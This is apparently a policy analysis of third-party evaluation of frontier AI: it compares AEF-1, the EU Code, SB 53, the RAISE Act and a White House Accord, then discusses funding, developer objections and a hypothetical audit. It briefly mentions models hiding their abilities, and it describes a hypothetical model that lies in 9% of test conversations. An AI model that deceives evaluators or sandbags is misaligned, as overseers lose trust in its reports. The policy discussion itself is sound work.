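The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Payment may not depend on the results, and evaluators choose their own methods and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The standard relies heavily on disclosure. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra, but it told its readers so. Outsiders cannot easily check whether evaluators comply. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026)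 applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects and had to judge access and independence from outward signs, because the contracts were secret.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Signatories must have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. A developer is exempt if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a large loophole while the field of evaluators is so small.

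The Code's strongest protections cover outside testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. They may not delay publication by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk. Evaluators invited to test before release depend much more on their contracts for protection.

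California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not require an outside evaluation. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Developers that redact these documents must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects developers' employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger, but outside evaluators' staff do not get the same protection because they are not the developers' employees.

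New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of later amendments, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Of the three American government texts, only the White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies to hire an outside auditor. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether each company's controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. But The National Law Review points out that the Accord does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to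 publish the results. It also has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes the president as calling the standards "morally binding".

| | AEF-1 | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but tied to EU law | Law, fines up to $1 million per violation | Law from 2027, fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Voluntary |
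| Outside evaluation | Sets conditions for it | Required, with exceptions | Developer discloses any use of it | Developer discloses any use of it | Promised |
| Who chooses the evaluator | No rule | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Payment | Cannot depend on results | No rule on fees | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Access | Enough for the task, with limits disclosed | Specific versions, usually at least 20 working days | No rule | No rule | No rule |
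| Publication | Evaluator controls its analysis and discloses limits | Limited delay for testing after release | Developer must explain redactions in its own documents | Similar to California | No rule |
| Inspection of evaluators | None | None | None | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | No rule | Developers promise not to retaliate against staff | Protects some safety staff | No special protection | No rule |

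These texts all leave the choice of evaluator to the developer, and none creates a body to inspect evaluators. AEF-1 and the EU Code address informal pressure most directly, but neither guarantees that a developer will invite an evaluator back.

The companies set dates for the Accord at a meeting with officials on 3 December. As Stan reported, each promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

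These deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check, and the company writes those standards itself. If the board committee first meets in January, it will have had no part in choosing the auditor, so the managers under review could choose both the auditor and the standards.

In an October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and enforce it. The Accord gives officials no such power, although its text says "it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force is due to report within 120 days, which would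 be about 1 February 2027.

Congress or the courts could still override California's and New York's laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge some state AI laws in court and to draft a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

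### Auditors who criticise the Accord

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both meet the Accord's terms with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if developers had to buy them.

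A second critic, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), is open about the commercial interest. The article's summary argues that a credible market would protect the public and keep careful auditors from being undercut. That is a fair point, since a developer may well prefer an auditor that is cheaper and asks fewer questions. But rules written around accreditation would suit established audit firms better than small research groups such as METR, which may understand the models better.

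These interests are a reason to scrutinize the remedies auditors propose, but the gaps auditors describe are real. The National Law Review identified the same gaps, and anyone can confirm them by reading the one-page Accord.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer. One is that insurers could pay. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to want accurate reports. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it has agreed to cover. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, and an insurer that has excluded biological attacks gains nothing by paying an evaluator to assess the risk of them. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

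Business customers in sensitive fields such as health care could also pay, since they want reliable products. But each would benefit from a published report whether or not it had contributed, so many would probably let others pay.

An industry levy avoids this problem by making every developer contribute. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a small levy of 0.2% would raise $1 million from a developer at that threshold, roughly the minimum cost that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a second-level audit.

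Deciding who would hand out the money is harder. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pool resources in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first capital coming from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. If the Forum also chose the recipients, an evaluator that had offended one developer might worry about losing money from all of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting funds and distributing them as separate problems, which seems wise. A regulator could distribute the money instead, but evaluators would then have a reason to please the government, which may have its own quarrels with a developer or want that developer's products.

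Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these models, because there is little evidence about how well they work and it is unclear which would suit AI. But they compare the existing arrangement with the "rubber stamping" that occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and they call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Their caution is reasonable, since a badly designed fund could last for decades. But developers are signing contracts in the meantime, and evaluators that come to rely on the fees may later resist change. A trial could start small, with a fund paying for a few evaluations that developers would otherwise commission themselves.

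### Developers' objections

Developers accept outside evaluation in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes it as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise, but only "where appropriate" and as a complement to a company's own assessments. Most of the disagreement is over who decides when outside evaluation is appropriate.

Security is the most serious objection. An evaluator with deep access could leak a model's weights or carry trade secrets to a rival, and each additional evaluator gives hackers another target. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already handle similar risks in mergers, where small "clean teams" examine secret documents in a controlled room and take no part in decisions that could exploit what they learn. Evaluators could work on the developer's premises with monitored computers, and each could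 see only part of the material. Some technical methods keep both the model and the tests secret during an evaluation. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have taken part in a trial of one such method, but the trial used only small models that were not in commercial use.

These are good reasons to control how evaluators get access, but they don't justify letting a developer control the conclusions. An evaluator can write that it disagrees with a developer's risk assessment without revealing any model weights.

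A second-level audit for about $1 million is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing, though it would also take up senior engineers' time and might delay a release. The same audit could ruin a start-up. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might abandon products rather than pay for even a basic audit, so they would ask more of the most advanced developers. A threshold like this could miss a small company's specialised model that is unimpressive in general but dangerous in one field, such as biology.

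The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. If a law suddenly required demanding audits of every developer, auditors might rush the work or hire unqualified people. Brundage and colleagues think basic audits could probably cover most of the industry, but only by drawing on people outside these groups, such as university researchers and staff at large accounting firms. Experience of financial audits does not teach someone how to detect a model that hides its abilities, so a few groups would still have to do the most demanding work.

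This shortage is a good reason to phase in compulsory audits, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on disclosure, contact logs or the right to report redactions, because those rules need hardly any additional experts.

### One evaluation under stronger terms

Suppose Calder is about to release a new model under stronger rules. An independent body draws Harrow at random from the four evaluators able to do the work. A fund financed by all developers pays Harrow a fixed fee. Harrow has access to Calder's major models for three years. It gets at least 20 working days to test each one, and a version without safeguards. Harrow's lead analyst owns no Calder shares and may not work for Calder for a year after the contract ends.

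Before testing, Harrow records that it will write "repeatedly" if the model lies in more than 5% of conversations. The model lies in 36 out of 400, or 9%. Calder reads the draft and asks for "occasionally", arguing that the test conversations were unusual. Harrow keeps "repeatedly", adds a sentence about the conversations, and prints Calder's request and its own answer in an appendix. Calder also removes a working method of attacking a hospital's computers from the draft. Harrow tells readers that it does not disagree with Calder about anything in the removed passage and that its conclusions do not depend on that passage. Two months later, a second team repeats the test on the stored version of the model and finds that it lies in 8% of conversations.

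The analyst may still soften passages for which Harrow set no threshold in advance. She has friends at Calder, and she thinks it is more careful than its competitors and deserves some credit for that. She may also want a job there once the year is up. Calder still decides which documents to mention, and Harrow cannot ask for a record it does not know about. The three other evaluators on the list know Calder's staff too, so the second team may share Harrow's sympathies. Harrow's director still has to decide whether a model that lies in 9% of difficult conversations is safe enough to release, and repeating the measurements cannot settle that.
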